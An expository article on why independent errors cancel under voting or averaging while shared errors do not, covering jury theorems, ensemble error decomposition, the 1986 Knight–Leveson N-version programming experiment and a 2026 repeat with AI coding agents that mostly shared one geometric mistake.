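# Cross-checking by independent specialists and correlated errors in a single AI model

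## Why independent errors cancel and shared errors do not

Cross-checking means having a second person or system judge a claim to find errors in the first judgement. Aircraft makers, nuclear regulators, hospitals and intelligence agencies depend on it, and they have usually arranged it among specialists, who are competent in one field and judge mainly within it. A single language model, an AI system that learns from large amounts of text to produce text of its own, can instead answer questions in hydrology, law and structural engineering. It can also act as the integrator, the party that combines knowledge from several fields into one judgement. Whether that is wise depends partly on the model's accuracy and partly on whether anyone else in the process would make different mistakes.

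A water authority might have to decide whether to raise an old dam by three metres. It could hire a hydrologist to estimate the largest flood the reservoir must hold, a geologist to judge whether the rock can bear the extra load, an engineer to calculate the stresses in the wall, and an economist to compare the value of the stored water with the cost. Or it could give the same surveys and records to one model and ask for a recommendation. If the flood estimate is too low, the team of specialists has some chance of noticing, because the engineer has seen flood figures for other dams. The model can also recheck its own estimate, but whatever made the figure too low, perhaps a standard formula that does not suit the region, is still present when it does.

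The team's advantage, however, is limited to claims that at least two of its members can judge. If only the geologist can read the drill cores, the team has one opinion about the rock, just as the model does, and nobody will catch the geologist's mistake.

Two or more judges assessing the same claim can combine their work by voting on an answer, averaging their estimates, or having one judge inspect another's work. The arithmetic differs between these methods, and an arrangement that helps with one can be useless for another. With all three methods, the gain depends on joint failures, the cases where every judge consulted, or a voting majority of them, is wrong.

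### Voting on an answer

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the classic theorem about voting in 1785. In the theorem, as described in *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2021), a group chooses between two possible answers by majority vote, as when a jury decides between guilt and innocence. Each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and the voters err independently, so one being wrong makes it no more likely that another is wrong. Under these conditions, a larger group is more often right, and its accuracy approaches certainty as it grows.

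Three independent judges who are each right 80% of the time reach a correct majority in 89.6% of cases. All three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384, for a total of 0.896. With five such judges the majority is correct in 94.2% of cases, and with nine it is correct in 98.0%. Voting makes the result worse when each judge is wrong more often than right. Three independent judges who are each right 40% of the time reach a correct majority in only 35.2% of cases.

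Suppose each judge is still right 80% of the time, but one question in ten contains a trap that catches everybody. On the remaining questions, each judge errs independently one time in nine. A majority vote is then right 86.9% of the time with three judges and 89.9% with nine. Adding more judges can't raise this above 90%, because extra votes remove only the errors that the judges don't share. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) regard independence as a premise that real voters notoriously violate, and they replace Condorcet's theorem with a more modest one in which large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups.

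Statisticians measure the sharing with a correlation, r. It is 0 when one judge's errors carry no information about another's, and 1 when both err on exactly the same cases. From it they compute an effective number of judges, the number of fully independent judges that would be worth as much as the actual group. The derivation is short. Suppose every judge's error has the same variance and every pair of judges has correlation r. The average of n such errors then has (1 + (n − 1)r)/n times the variance of a single error, while the average of m independent errors has 1/m times that variance. Setting the two equal gives

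m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For three judges, m is 2.1 at a correlation of 0.2 and 1.2 at a correlation of 0.77. As n grows, m approaches 1/r.

| Error correlation r | Three judges are worth | Ten judges are worth | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a real case close to the row for 0.2, in which a panel of ten AI judges had a mean error correlation of 0.206 and was equivalent to 3.51 independent judges.

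*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that the formula for the effective number describes the averaging of errors after they are rescaled to a common size. The formula does not give the accuracy of a majority vote, which depends on where the errors fall as well as on how strongly they correlate. A low effective number also does not show whether a panel beats its best member. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) computed 2.18 effective votes for nine language models, and the best single model matched or beat the panel on every dataset. He attributes this to correlated judges diluting the best judge's vote with weaker votes that add little. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports an effective number of about 2.6 for 21 judge configurations, but its panel outperformed every member.

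### Averaging estimates

Many questions in a decision like the dam's have a number for an answer, and the natural way to combine several numbers is to average them. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, found an exact account of what averaging gains. They were working on groups of neural networks, programs that learn a function from examples, but the algebra holds for any set of estimates:

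group's squared error = average individual squared error − spread of opinions

The spread is the average squared difference between the individual estimates and the group's mean. The result follows because each member's error is the member's difference from the group mean plus the group mean's difference from the truth. Squaring this sum and averaging over the members gives the spread plus the group's own squared error. The cross term vanishes because differences from a mean sum to zero.

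Suppose the true size of the worst flood is 1,000 cubic metres per second, and three hydrologists estimate 900, 1,050 and 1,110. The mean of their estimates is 1,020, which is off by 20, while the best single estimate is off by 50. The squared errors of the three estimates average 8,200, and their squared distances from the mean average 7,800. The difference, 400, is the squared error of the mean.

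Now suppose that all three had relied on a rainfall record that misses a run of wet years, and that this lowered each estimate by 100. The estimates are now 800, 950 and 1,010, with a mean of 920. The average individual squared error has risen to 14,200. The spread is still 7,800, so the group's squared error is 6,400 and the group is off by 80. One hydrologist is off by only 10, but nobody in the group can know which one. Someone who saw only the three estimates would find the same amount of disagreement as before and no sign that anything had gone wrong.

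Krogh and Vedelsby point out that the spread is a lower limit on the members' average squared error, because the group's squared error cannot be negative. The spread can be computed without knowing the truth, and when it is large, at least one member must be badly wrong. They also note that low disagreement need not mean low error, and that a million identical networks carry no more information than one.

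They also tried to increase disagreement by training each of five networks on a different part of the data. This made each network less accurate, because it had fewer examples to learn from, but they hoped the added disagreement would more than make up for it. In the experiment they show, withholding 40 of the 200 examples from each network left the group's error about the same. In other set-ups, withholding examples sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. Disagreement was more useful for choosing new training examples. From 800 random candidates, they chose the one on which the networks disagreed most, had it labelled, and added it to the training set. The group's error fell faster this way than with examples picked at random.

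### Hard cases and separate judges

The obvious way to get independent errors is to keep the judges apart so that they cannot copy each other's mistakes. In the 1970s and 1980s, software designers hoped to do this by having several teams write separate programs to the same specification. A computer would then take the majority output. If each program failed once in a thousand runs and the failures were independent, two programs would fail together once in a million runs.

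Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed why separation is not enough in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. Their model considers the population of programs that competent teams might write for a task and defines θ(x) as the share of that population that fails on input x. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) call θ the "difficulty function" in *Modelling software design diversity*, a step-by-step tutorial on the model. The same reasoning applies to judges and cases in place of programs and inputs.

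Pick two programs at random, with no contact between the teams. On a given input x each fails with probability θ(x), and knowing that the first failed gives no information about the second, so both fail with probability θ(x)². In that sense the two teams really are independent. But nobody knows in advance which input will arrive, so the figure that matters is the average of θ² over all inputs. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, and therefore

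P(both fail) = (mean failure rate)² + variance of difficulty

The first term is what independence would give. The second cannot be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. One judge's failure is evidence that the case is difficult, and the next judge is more likely to fail on a difficult case too. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins and two equally likely conditions. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under the other. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails with probability 0.26 instead of 0.25.

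The effect is tiny with coins, but it becomes large when the difficulty is concentrated in a few cases. Suppose half of all judges fail on each of the hardest tenth of cases, and nobody fails on the rest. The mean failure rate is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so each judge is right 95% of the time. If errors were independent, two judges would both fail on 0.05² = 0.0025 of cases, or one in 400. They actually both fail on 0.1 × 0.5² = 0.025 of cases, or one in 40. The difference, 0.0225, is the variance of difficulty. Once the first judge has failed, the second has a 50% chance of failing too, compared with 5% if errors were independent.

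In this example, the benefit of extra judges also depends on how they are used. A second judge who inspects the first one's work halves the errors that get through, from 5% to 2.5%, provided that the inspector works each case afresh and disagreements are resolved correctly. Adding judges to a majority vote does not reduce errors. Each judge has an even chance of being wrong on a hard case, so a majority of three, or of 301, does too, and the group fails on 5% of cases, just as one judge does. If the judges' errors were independent, a majority of three would fail on only 0.7%. The error correlation here is 0.47, at which the formula gives an effective number of about 1.5 for three judges, although in a vote they do no better than one.

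If more than half of all judges get the hard cases wrong, a majority vote makes things worse. Eckhardt and Lee give an example in which 60% of programs fail on a small set of inputs. With three programs, the majority fails on those inputs about 65% of the time, and the failure rate approaches 100% as more programs are added. In another of their examples, seven versions are best and each additional one makes the system worse. They also prove that if no input causes more than half of the population of programs to fail, majority voting is on average at least as reliable as a single program.

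Even rare difficult inputs can make voting much less reliable than independence would predict. In Eckhardt and Lee's main example, almost 99% of inputs cause no failures in any program, and even the worst inputs cause only a tenth of the programs to fail. The average program fails twice in 10,000 runs. Getting the vote's failure rate below one in a billion takes seventeen programs, whereas five would be enough if failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee invented these distributions because nobody had measured any, and they ask for data at the end of the paper. Soon afterwards, an experiment that John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986 found more joint failures than independence would predict. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents and also found more.

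The model cannot supply a number for a particular pair of judges. Its results are averages over everyone who might have done the job, and θ is hardly ever known, since estimating it would take many separate attempts at the same case. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that the reliability of a pair has to be measured directly, because the reliabilities of its two members do not determine it. In their small example, a single program fails on 0.58% of demands and a pair fails together on 0.37%, whereas multiplying the single rates would have given 0.003%.

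### Different methods

Eckhardt and Lee assume that all judges come from one population, so that what is hard for one tends to be hard for the next. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that assumption. Design diversity is the general name for building several versions of a system in the hope that they will not share faults, and in Eckhardt and Lee's model the versions differ only because separate teams happen to work differently. Engineers can also force diversity, by making the teams use different programming languages or test methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B, and for a program built by method A and another built by method B

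P(both fail) = (mean failure rate of A) × (mean failure rate of B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. This happens when the cases that are hard for A tend to be easy for B, and the pair then does better than two independent judges would.

Suppose methods A and B each fail half the time on a tenth of cases, so each fails on 5% of all cases. How often they fail together depends on how much their hard cases overlap. If the hard cases are the same, both methods fail on 2.5% of all cases, as before. If half of B's hard cases are also hard for A, the figure is 1.25%. If the hard cases overlap only as much as expected by chance, it is 0.25%, the same as for independent errors. If they do not overlap, it is zero.

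Negatively correlated errors do occur. Bishop's *Review of Software Design Diversity* (1995) describes tests on programs for a nuclear reactor's protection system, in which the correlation between pairs of faults ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. In the most negative pairs, the fault in one program could only produce a wrong "1" and the fault in the other could only produce a wrong "0", so the two could never be wrong at the same time. The same would be true of two human reviewers if one erred only by raising false alarms and the other only by missing real problems.

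Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming negative correlation for a real system before building and testing it. They defend a weaker claim: two methods will hardly ever have identical difficulty functions, so a pair built by different methods should on average fail together less often than a pair built by one method, other things being equal.

Accuracy and independence often have to be traded against each other. The judge of type A is wrong on 5% of cases, all of them in the hard tenth. A second judge of the same type misses half of A's errors, so both are wrong on 2.5% of cases. A judge of type B who is wrong 30% of the time on every sort of case is six times as error-prone as A, but misses only 30% of A's errors. A and B are therefore wrong together on just 1.5% of cases, which makes B the better inspector. If B's error rate were 60%, they would be wrong together on 3% of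 cases, and B would be the worse inspector. An inspector's ability to catch errors depends on its error rate on the cases the first judge gets wrong, and overall accuracy is a poor guide to that. However, on a yes-or-no question, the B who errs 30% of the time would also object to A's correct answer in 28.5% of all cases, and somebody would have to sort those objections out.

Littlewood and colleagues mention that a majority vote among three programs built by different methods may even be less reliable than a vote among three built by the same method, although each program is equally reliable on its own. For example, suppose 3% of cases are hard and fall into three equal groups, and each of three judges fails only on a different two of the groups. Each judge is then wrong on 2% of all cases, but on each hard case two of the three are wrong, so the majority is wrong on 3%. The judges would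 do very well if they inspected one another's work instead of voting, because at least one of them is right on every case.

### The case for a single model

The argument so far applies when each of the several judges is about as good as the single judge they replace. If they are worse, the single judge can do better. Suppose a single judge is wrong on 2% of cases and three independent judges are each wrong on 10%. The majority of the three is wrong on 2.8% of cases (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028). That figure assumes perfect independence, which the previous pages give reasons not to expect, and shared errors would raise it. It takes five independent judges at 10%, whose majority is wrong on 0.9% of cases, to beat the single judge.

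The comparison favours the model more when the team has only one specialist per field. Suppose the dam decision depends on three claims from three fields, and goes wrong if any of them is wrong. If each specialist errs on 10% of claims and none can check another's work, the team gets all three right 73% of the time. A model that errs on 2% of claims in every field gets all three right 94% of the time. Correlation would raise the model's figure, because if its mistakes in different fields tend to fall on the same decisions, fewer decisions contain a mistake. Shared errors do harm when a second judgement is supposed to catch mistakes in the first, but nobody in this team can provide a second judgement.

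A team can make up for its members' higher error rates by having them check each other's work. If two independent judges each miss a given error in 10% of cases, both miss it in 1%, which is better than the model's 2%. The model gains much less from checking its own work if it tends to repeat its mistakes, and nothing if it always does. Adding a specialist who errs on 10% of cases, independently of the model, would reduce the model's 2% error rate to 0.2%. So a much weaker judge can be useful alongside a strong one, for the same reason as the error-prone inspector above.

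Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue in *Jury Theorems* that there is a "fundamental tension" between competence and independence, the two premises on which most jury theorems rest. People become competent by studying the same evidence, learning the same methods and reading the same experts, each of which also gives them errors in common. Four hydrologists from one graduate school may well be better than four amateurs, but they may all use the same unsuitable flood formula. An authority that wanted independence above everything else would have to hire people who had learned different things, some of whom would be less competent. In Krogh and Vedelsby's work on the best weights for a group, a member can likewise be so inaccurate, or so correlated with the rest, that its best weight is zero.

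A more specific argument for the single model is that it may already combine the knowledge of many people, because a language model learns by imitating text from a very large number of them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested whether such a model can outperform the best of the people it imitates. They used chess, where ratings clearly measure skill. They trained three small models, with 50 million parameters each, on human games from the website Lichess to predict the next character in the written record of a game. The training games came only from players rated below 1000 for the first model, 1300 for the second and 1500 for the third. The models received neither the rules of chess nor a picture of the board. The researchers then had each model play 300 games against Stockfish, a standard chess program, to work out its rating.

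The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, higher than any player whose games they had learned from (elsewhere the paper gives about 1450 for the first model). This happened only at low temperature. Temperature controls how often a model picks something other than its most likely next move. At temperature 1, the model reproduces the mixture of moves its players made, including blunders, and Zhang and colleagues prove that under their assumptions such a mixture can never beat the best player in it. Near temperature 0, the model always plays the most common choice, as if the players had taken a majority vote. If weak players blunder in different positions, the vote removes the blunders. Low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but the benefit was concentrated in a small share of positions,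 with gains of more than 5 points in some.

The third model also ended up near 1500, but that was only the level of the best players in its data. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity, and they did find that players' moves in common positions varied less in the games that went up to 1500 than in the lower-rated sets. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random slips, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random slips. The 1500-rated players all fail to see something that the 2000-rated player sees, so a vote among them cannot supply it. With three models and one game, this explanation is plausible rather than demonstrated, though it is what one would expect from Condorcet's theorem when errors are shared. Zhang and colleagues write that the effect removes errors and is no evidence that a model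 can find solutions that no human expert could devise.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by some of the same researchers, makes the role of shared errors explicit. The researchers built an artificial world of facts about fictional people and places, and had simulated experts write paragraphs about it. In the first experiment, each expert got a fixed share of the facts right, with the mistakes scattered at random. A language model trained on paragraphs by 100 experts who were each right about only 20% of the facts answered over 80% of questions correctly. The experts' wrong answers were all different, so the correct answer was the most common even when only a small minority gave it. Abreu and colleagues note that real people's mistakes are not scattered like this. Non-experts often hold the same misconception about a topic, and the misconception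 then becomes the most common answer.

The paper describes two further ways in which a model can do better than its sources, and both are relevant to the integrator's job. In "skill selection", the model relies on the sources that know the subject. This works if people write more about what they understand, so that lawyers, for example, write most of the text about law. When the simulated experts kept closely to their own areas, and there were enough of them, the model became highly accurate even though each expert knew only a fraction of the facts. In "skill generalization", the model combines facts that no single source had put together. The paper's example is a cryptographer and a lawyer who reason together about whether an embargo on an algorithm is legal, a question for which an authority would otherwise have to assemble a team.

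A model that learned in this way gives something like the majority vote of the people it learned from, which can greatly reduce scattered mistakes. But the user cannot ask those people again separately, and asking the model a second time at low temperature mostly returns the same answer. The theory covers only learning by imitation. Zhang and colleagues leave aside the further training that developers give to chatbots, which may remove some shared errors and add others. In the dam example, if most of what has been written about the river comes from hydrologists who know that the standard flood formula fails there, a model could learn this and outdo a visiting expert. If most of it comes from people who applied the formula without questioning it, the model will probably apply it too, and will find nothing wrong when it checks.

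## Many programs for one specification: the 1986 experiment and its 2026 repeat with AI agents

Software engineers have directly measured whether people who work separately make different mistakes. In the late 1970s, Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed N-version programming, which puts the outputs of separately written programs to a vote.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), list some of the savings that people expected from writing several versions of a program. A developer could run two versions on a huge number of test cases and count every agreement as a correct answer, without having to find the right answers some other way. Each version could also be less reliable than a lone program would have to be. Someone suggested buying the versions by mail order from hobbyists. All of these savings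 depend on the versions rarely being wrong together. If two programs share a fault, they can agree on a wrong answer, and the comparison counts it as right. Two earlier experiments had checked their programs by comparing outputs, so they could easily have missed errors the programs shared.

### The 1986 experiment

John Knight, at the University of Virginia, and Nancy Leveson, at the University of California, Irvine, had 27 students, nine in Virginia and eighteen in Irvine, each write the same program for part of an imaginary anti-missile system. The program receives up to 100 points on a plane, representing radar echoes, and checks whether fifteen conditions hold. Most are geometric, such as whether at least one pair of consecutive points is more than a given distance apart. The program then combines the conditions in pairs, using AND or OR as specified in an input table, and uses the results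 to decide whether to launch an interceptor. Each run produces 241 true-or-false outputs: a grid of 225 combined conditions, a list of fifteen values, and the launch decision.

Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the project with each other but let them consult any reference books. They answered questions by email, and if a question exposed a flaw in the specification, they sent the answer to everyone. Few questions did, because an earlier experiment with the same problem had revealed ambiguities and Knight and Leveson had rewritten the text to address them. Each student received fifteen worked examples for debugging. Each finished program then had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set might have filtered out common faults.

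All 27 programs then ran on one million random cases. A program failed a case if it crashed or if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of the "gold program", a reference version that had already been through several million tests. Knight and Leveson estimated that a million such cases would correspond to about twenty years of real use.

Six of the programs never failed, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of cases, and the worst failed 9,656 times, or on about 1% of cases. Most were more reliable than their programmers had guessed.

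To test for independence, Knight and Leveson took each version's observed failure rate, p, and calculated how often versions would coincide by chance. If failures are independent, then on any one case

P(no version fails) = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

The probability that exactly one version fails comes from letting each version in turn be the one that fails and adding up the results. Subtracting both probabilities from 1 leaves P, the probability that two or more versions fail together. Over a million cases that comes to 127 joint failures, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a blog post on the experiment and its repeat. Knight and Leveson observed 1,255. The test statistic expresses the excess in standard deviations, where K is the observed number of joint failures and n the number of cases:

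z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P))

A value above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level, and the experiment gave 100.51.

Most joint failures involved two, three or four versions, but on two cases eight of the 27 failed at once. Having programmers on opposite sides of the country did little to prevent joint failures. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 cases, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them. Version 20 failed on 936 of the million cases, so if the two versions had failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would have been 0.3.

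### What the students got wrong

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, some of them ordinary slips. One student forgot to set a function's result along one path, so the program used whatever was in memory and failed 607 times. Another typed y[i] instead of y[j], which caused 1,297 failures.

About half of all the faults involved two or more programs. For example, more than one student checked whether three points lie on a straight line by looking at the angle at one of them, but forgot that the angle can be 180 degrees as well as 0. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not after rounding.

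Knight and Leveson doubt that the specification was to blame and offer two other explanations. Some parts of the problem may be harder than others, which is the idea behind Eckhardt and Lee's model. Or compilers and tests may catch most one-off slips but miss misconceptions, which would make the remaining faults more alike.

Versions can also fail together without sharing a mistake. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) traced the failures to their faults and found that apparently different errors sometimes made programs fail on the same inputs. Bishop describes a mechanism that could contribute to this. The 241 outputs show only combinations of the fifteen conditions. If a program gets one condition wrong but joins it by OR to another that is true, the result is still true, which masks the error. Whether this happens depends on the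 input, and every version receives the same input, so errors in different versions tend to show up together. Bishop reports an analysis in which masking could multiply joint failures by ten or even a hundred, and he thinks the launch problem may be close to a worst case. Since the excess in 1986 was about tenfold, masking could account for a good part of it, but it does not explain why several students made the same mistake.

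### The dispute

The method's advocates did not accept the result. Avizienis and three of his former students at UCLA, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, criticised the experiment in a series of papers. Nearly five years after their first report, Knight and Leveson answered them point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The main complaint was about the experiment's method. Avizienis wrote of a "casual programming process" and conjectured that a rigorous one would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. Knight and Leveson replied that they had followed his published definition of N-version programming, and that their programs failed on an average of only 0.07% of test cases. In the one UCLA experiment with a published failure rate for individual versions, that rate was 27%, although Knight and Leveson conceded that its test cases may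 have been unusually hard.

The critics also pointed to a newer UCLA experiment in which six teams wrote a flight-control program in six languages. The teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults does not test whether programs fail independently, because different faults can cause failures on the same input. They added that nobody had measured how often the UCLA programs failed together. They also argued that the experiment's 64-page specification described the algorithms in such detail that the six versions had practically the same design.

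Joseph pointed out that a vote delivers a wrong answer only if the wrong outputs agree, which matters for any kind of cross-check. If they differ, the system can at least detect that something is wrong. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no output when one is needed has also failed. That seems right for a missile interceptor, but less so for a decision that can wait while somebody investigates. Knight and Leveson had also recounted the votes separately for each output, as one critic wanted, and got identical results.

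Everyone in this dispute had used students, so the objection applied to all of them. Knight and Leveson mention that one Irvine participant with more than ten years of professional experience wrote a program with faults that caused failures coinciding with those of a program by a Virginia student with no professional experience.

Later experiments partly supported both sides. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* covers twenty programs for one task, in which fewer than 12% of the 61 faults showed any correlation. One shared fault affected as many as fourteen versions, but most shared faults were trivial and proper testing would have caught them, as the critics had maintained. Bishop's review covers a flight-control experiment with stricter procedures and much heavier testing, in which three versions together were on average about thirteen times as reliable as a single version.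 In a NASA experiment with twenty versions, the factor was only about four. Dependent failures limited the gain in both experiments.

ORA, a software-verification company that had worked through a program for the same specification, raised a different objection. Its *Verifying Launch Interceptor Routines With the Asymptotic Method* (1994) questions the gold program. In borderline cases, two sound formulas can round differently and give opposite true-or-false answers. If the gold program used one formula and several students used the other, all of those students would seem to fail together. ORA saw no reason why comparing cosines should be worse than comparing angles, and compared cosines in its own corrected code. Knight and Leveson had tried to prevent such effects by supplying a function that compares numbers to six digits. ORA's objection probably still weakens the cosine example, but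 it doesn't excuse a program whose writer forgot about 180 degrees.

### The same specification, given to coding agents

In June 2026, Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with coding agents, which are language models with software that lets them write files, run programs and correct their own work. They used 23 models in five agent systems and asked each model for one program in each of three languages (Pascal, Python and Rust), for a total of 69 programs. The agents received the original specification, fifteen examples and the comparison function.

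Of the 69 configurations, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 acceptance tests. Twelve of the others did not deliver the required program, five delivered one that crashed immediately, and four delivered one that gave at least one wrong answer.

In the million-case run, 27 of the 48 programs never failed, 20 failed fewer than 1,000 times each, and one failed 10,469 times. Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. The excess was far greater within a single language. There were 419 joint failures in each language, compared with an expected 24 for Python, 5 for Rust and 3 for Pascal.

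The number repeats because programs in all three languages failed on the same inputs. Ron and colleagues compared every pair of programs written in different languages where both had failed at least once. In 81 of these 146 pairs, the two programs failed on exactly the same cases. Using a different agent system did not help much either, since 87 of 158 pairs from different systems had identical failures.

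### The wrong circle

Most of these failures came from one geometric mistake. Condition 9 is met when some three points, a set number of places apart in the list, cannot fit inside or on a circle of a given radius. Condition 14 repeats that test and adds another with a second radius. The natural way to check this is to find the smallest circle that encloses the three points and compare its radius with the given one. Many of the agents' programs instead calculated the circumscribed circle, which passes through all three points.

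The points (0, 0), (6, 0) and (3, 1) form a flat triangle. A circle of radius 3 around (3, 0) contains all of them. The circumscribed circle, which passes through all three, has its centre at (3, −4) and a radius of 5. If the given radius is 4, the points fit inside a circle of that size, but a program that uses the circumscribed circle reports that they don't.

When all three angles of the triangle are acute, the smallest enclosing circle is the circumscribed circle, and the shortcut is correct. When one angle is obtuse, the smallest circle has the longest side as its diameter, and the circumscribed circle is larger. The program then goes wrong only if the given radius falls between the radii of the two circles, here between 3 and 5. The condition is also satisfied if any one set of three points does not fit, so another set often makes the answer right by accident, and the AND and OR combinations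 hide some of the remaining errors. As a result, a plain mistake in geometry can show up in only 419 cases out of a million. At that failure rate, a program has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests, and it would take about 7,000 tests to have a 95% chance of catching the mistake.

Ron and colleagues print part of a faulty Pascal program that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote. The program first checks that no two points are farther apart than the circle's diameter. That check is enough for an obtuse triangle, but the program still calculates the triangle's circumscribed circle and rejects the points if that circle is too big.

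By 1994, ORA had found the same mistake in code that students at Syracuse University had written for this specification. Geometry courses teach the circumscribed circle and a convenient formula for its radius, and both the students and the models had presumably learned from material that made it the obvious circle to calculate. Writing in Rust instead of Pascal does not correct a misunderstanding of the geometry.

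Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. This seems doubtful for the circle condition, since the specification states plainly that the test is whether the points can be contained within or on a circle. The explanation fits conditions 3 and 10 better, because they involve angles and the specification allows a programmer to measure an angle in either direction. The two directions are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but in very close cases the six-digit comparison can give different results. Some Gemini 3.1 Pro programs failed for this reason, which is much the same problem that ORA had raised about the students' cosines.

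### What the vote removed

Ron and colleagues also formed all 17,296 possible trios from the 48 programs and counted a trio's majority vote as failing on a case when at least two of its programs failed. Trios failed on an average of 131 cases, compared with 387 for single programs. 68% of trios never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. The worst trio failed 419 times, and the worst program failed 10,469 times.

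The published totals are consistent with 18 of the 48 programs failing on the same 419 inputs. In that case, 5,406 of the 17,296 possible trios contain at least two of the 18, and each of those trios fails 419 times. Averaged over all the trios, that is 130.96 failures per trio, and the reported mean is 130.99. So practically all the failures that remained after the vote came from this one shared set.

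On average, a single program had 387 failures, about 157 on the shared inputs and 230 on others. Most of the 230 came from the single worst program. Voting removed nearly all of the 230, because two programs in a trio rarely failed on the same one of those inputs, but it reduced the 157 only to 131. If two programs in a trio draw the wrong circle, they outvote the third even when it is right, so the trio does no better than one faulty program. The fault would gradually cause fewer failures as panels grew larger, because fewer than half of the 48 programs had it.

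The 27 programs that never failed complicate the case for voting. A developer who could have identified one of them would not have needed a vote, but 200 tests were not enough to tell them from the rest. They include all eleven programs from OpenAI's Codex that passed the acceptance tests, so a developer who used only Codex would have done better than one who mixed the five systems, though nobody could have known this in advance. A million cases without a failure is also consistent with a true failure rate of up to about three in a million. And because a failure was defined as disagreement with the reference program, a mistake shared by the reference and these 27 programs would not have counted as one.

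### Students and agents compared

The two experiments used the same specification and the same numbers of acceptance tests and cases, so their results can be compared to some extent. The first figure for trios in the students' column follows from Knight and Leveson's table of joint failures, and the figures in the last row follow from the failure rates.

| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
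|---|---|---|
| Programs in the million-case run | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Mean failures per program | 702 | 387 |
| Joint failures, observed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Joint failures, if independent | 127 | 115 |
| Mean failures per trio, observed | 37 | 131 |
| Mean failures per trio, if independent | about 1 | about 0.3 |

The agents' programs failed about half as often as the students', but a trio of the agents' programs failed more than three times as often as a trio of the students'. The students' errors were spread over many faults, and no more than eight of their 27 programs failed on any one case. On each of the 419 shared inputs, about 18 of the agents' 48 programs were wrong.

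A statistician would naturally hesitate to conclude much from this contrast, because a single fault produces nearly all of the agents' figure. Without conditions 9 and 14, the agents' trios would hardly ever have failed. The entry conditions also differed. All 27 students ended up with an admitted program, while the agents had one attempt each and 30% of them did not get a program admitted. The reference programs were different too, and the specification had been in print for forty years, so some of the models may have been trained on it or a solution to it.

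Shape of Code suggests that the students' higher failure rate reflects their inexperience, since later experiments with human programmers had much lower error rates. Whether those rates were lower depends on the measure. By Bishop's figures, the later programs had fewer faults per thousand lines, but according to Knight and Leveson's reply, the twenty NASA programs failed on 0.6% of cases on average, several times as often as the students' programs. The NASA programs solved a different problem, so comparing the failure rates shows little about who is the better programmer.

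### Twelve models on 224 problems

A result that depends on one fault in one specification needs a broader test. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues reported one in July 2026 in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had twelve models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages and with three styles of prompt. They discarded programs that failed three basic tests and ran the rest on about thirty further tests per problem. The models, which included GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, were mostly small or old by the standards of late 2026. The study also left out problems that nearly all programs solved or nearly all failed.

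Their main measure is the share of the possible gain in reliability that voting achieved. The possible gain is the difference between the reliability of a group's average member and the reliability the group would have if its members failed independently. If independence would have added ten percentage points and voting added four, the score is 0.4. Groups of three scored 0.43 and groups of five scored 0.44. Voting raised reliability from 0.88 for the average program to 0.90 with three programs and 0.91 with five.

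When one model wrote all the programs, the score fell to 0.27 for three programs and 0.24 for five. For all twelve models, combining a model's programs with those of other models captured more of the available gain than combining them with more of its own. Changing the programming language made a smaller difference. Trios written in one language scored 0.37, and mixed trios scored 0.44. Changing the prompt made hardly any difference, even though one of the three prompts asked for unconventional solutions.

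These scores measure only how much a group gains from voting, and a group can gain little because its members are already good. Single-model groups were slightly more reliable than mixed groups, at 0.92 against 0.90 for trios, because the strongest models supplied a large share of the single-model groups. The best model, GPT-OSS, reached a reliability of 0.98 alone, and no combination beat it. The pair closest to independence, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 0.59 of the available gain with three programs and 0.69 with five.

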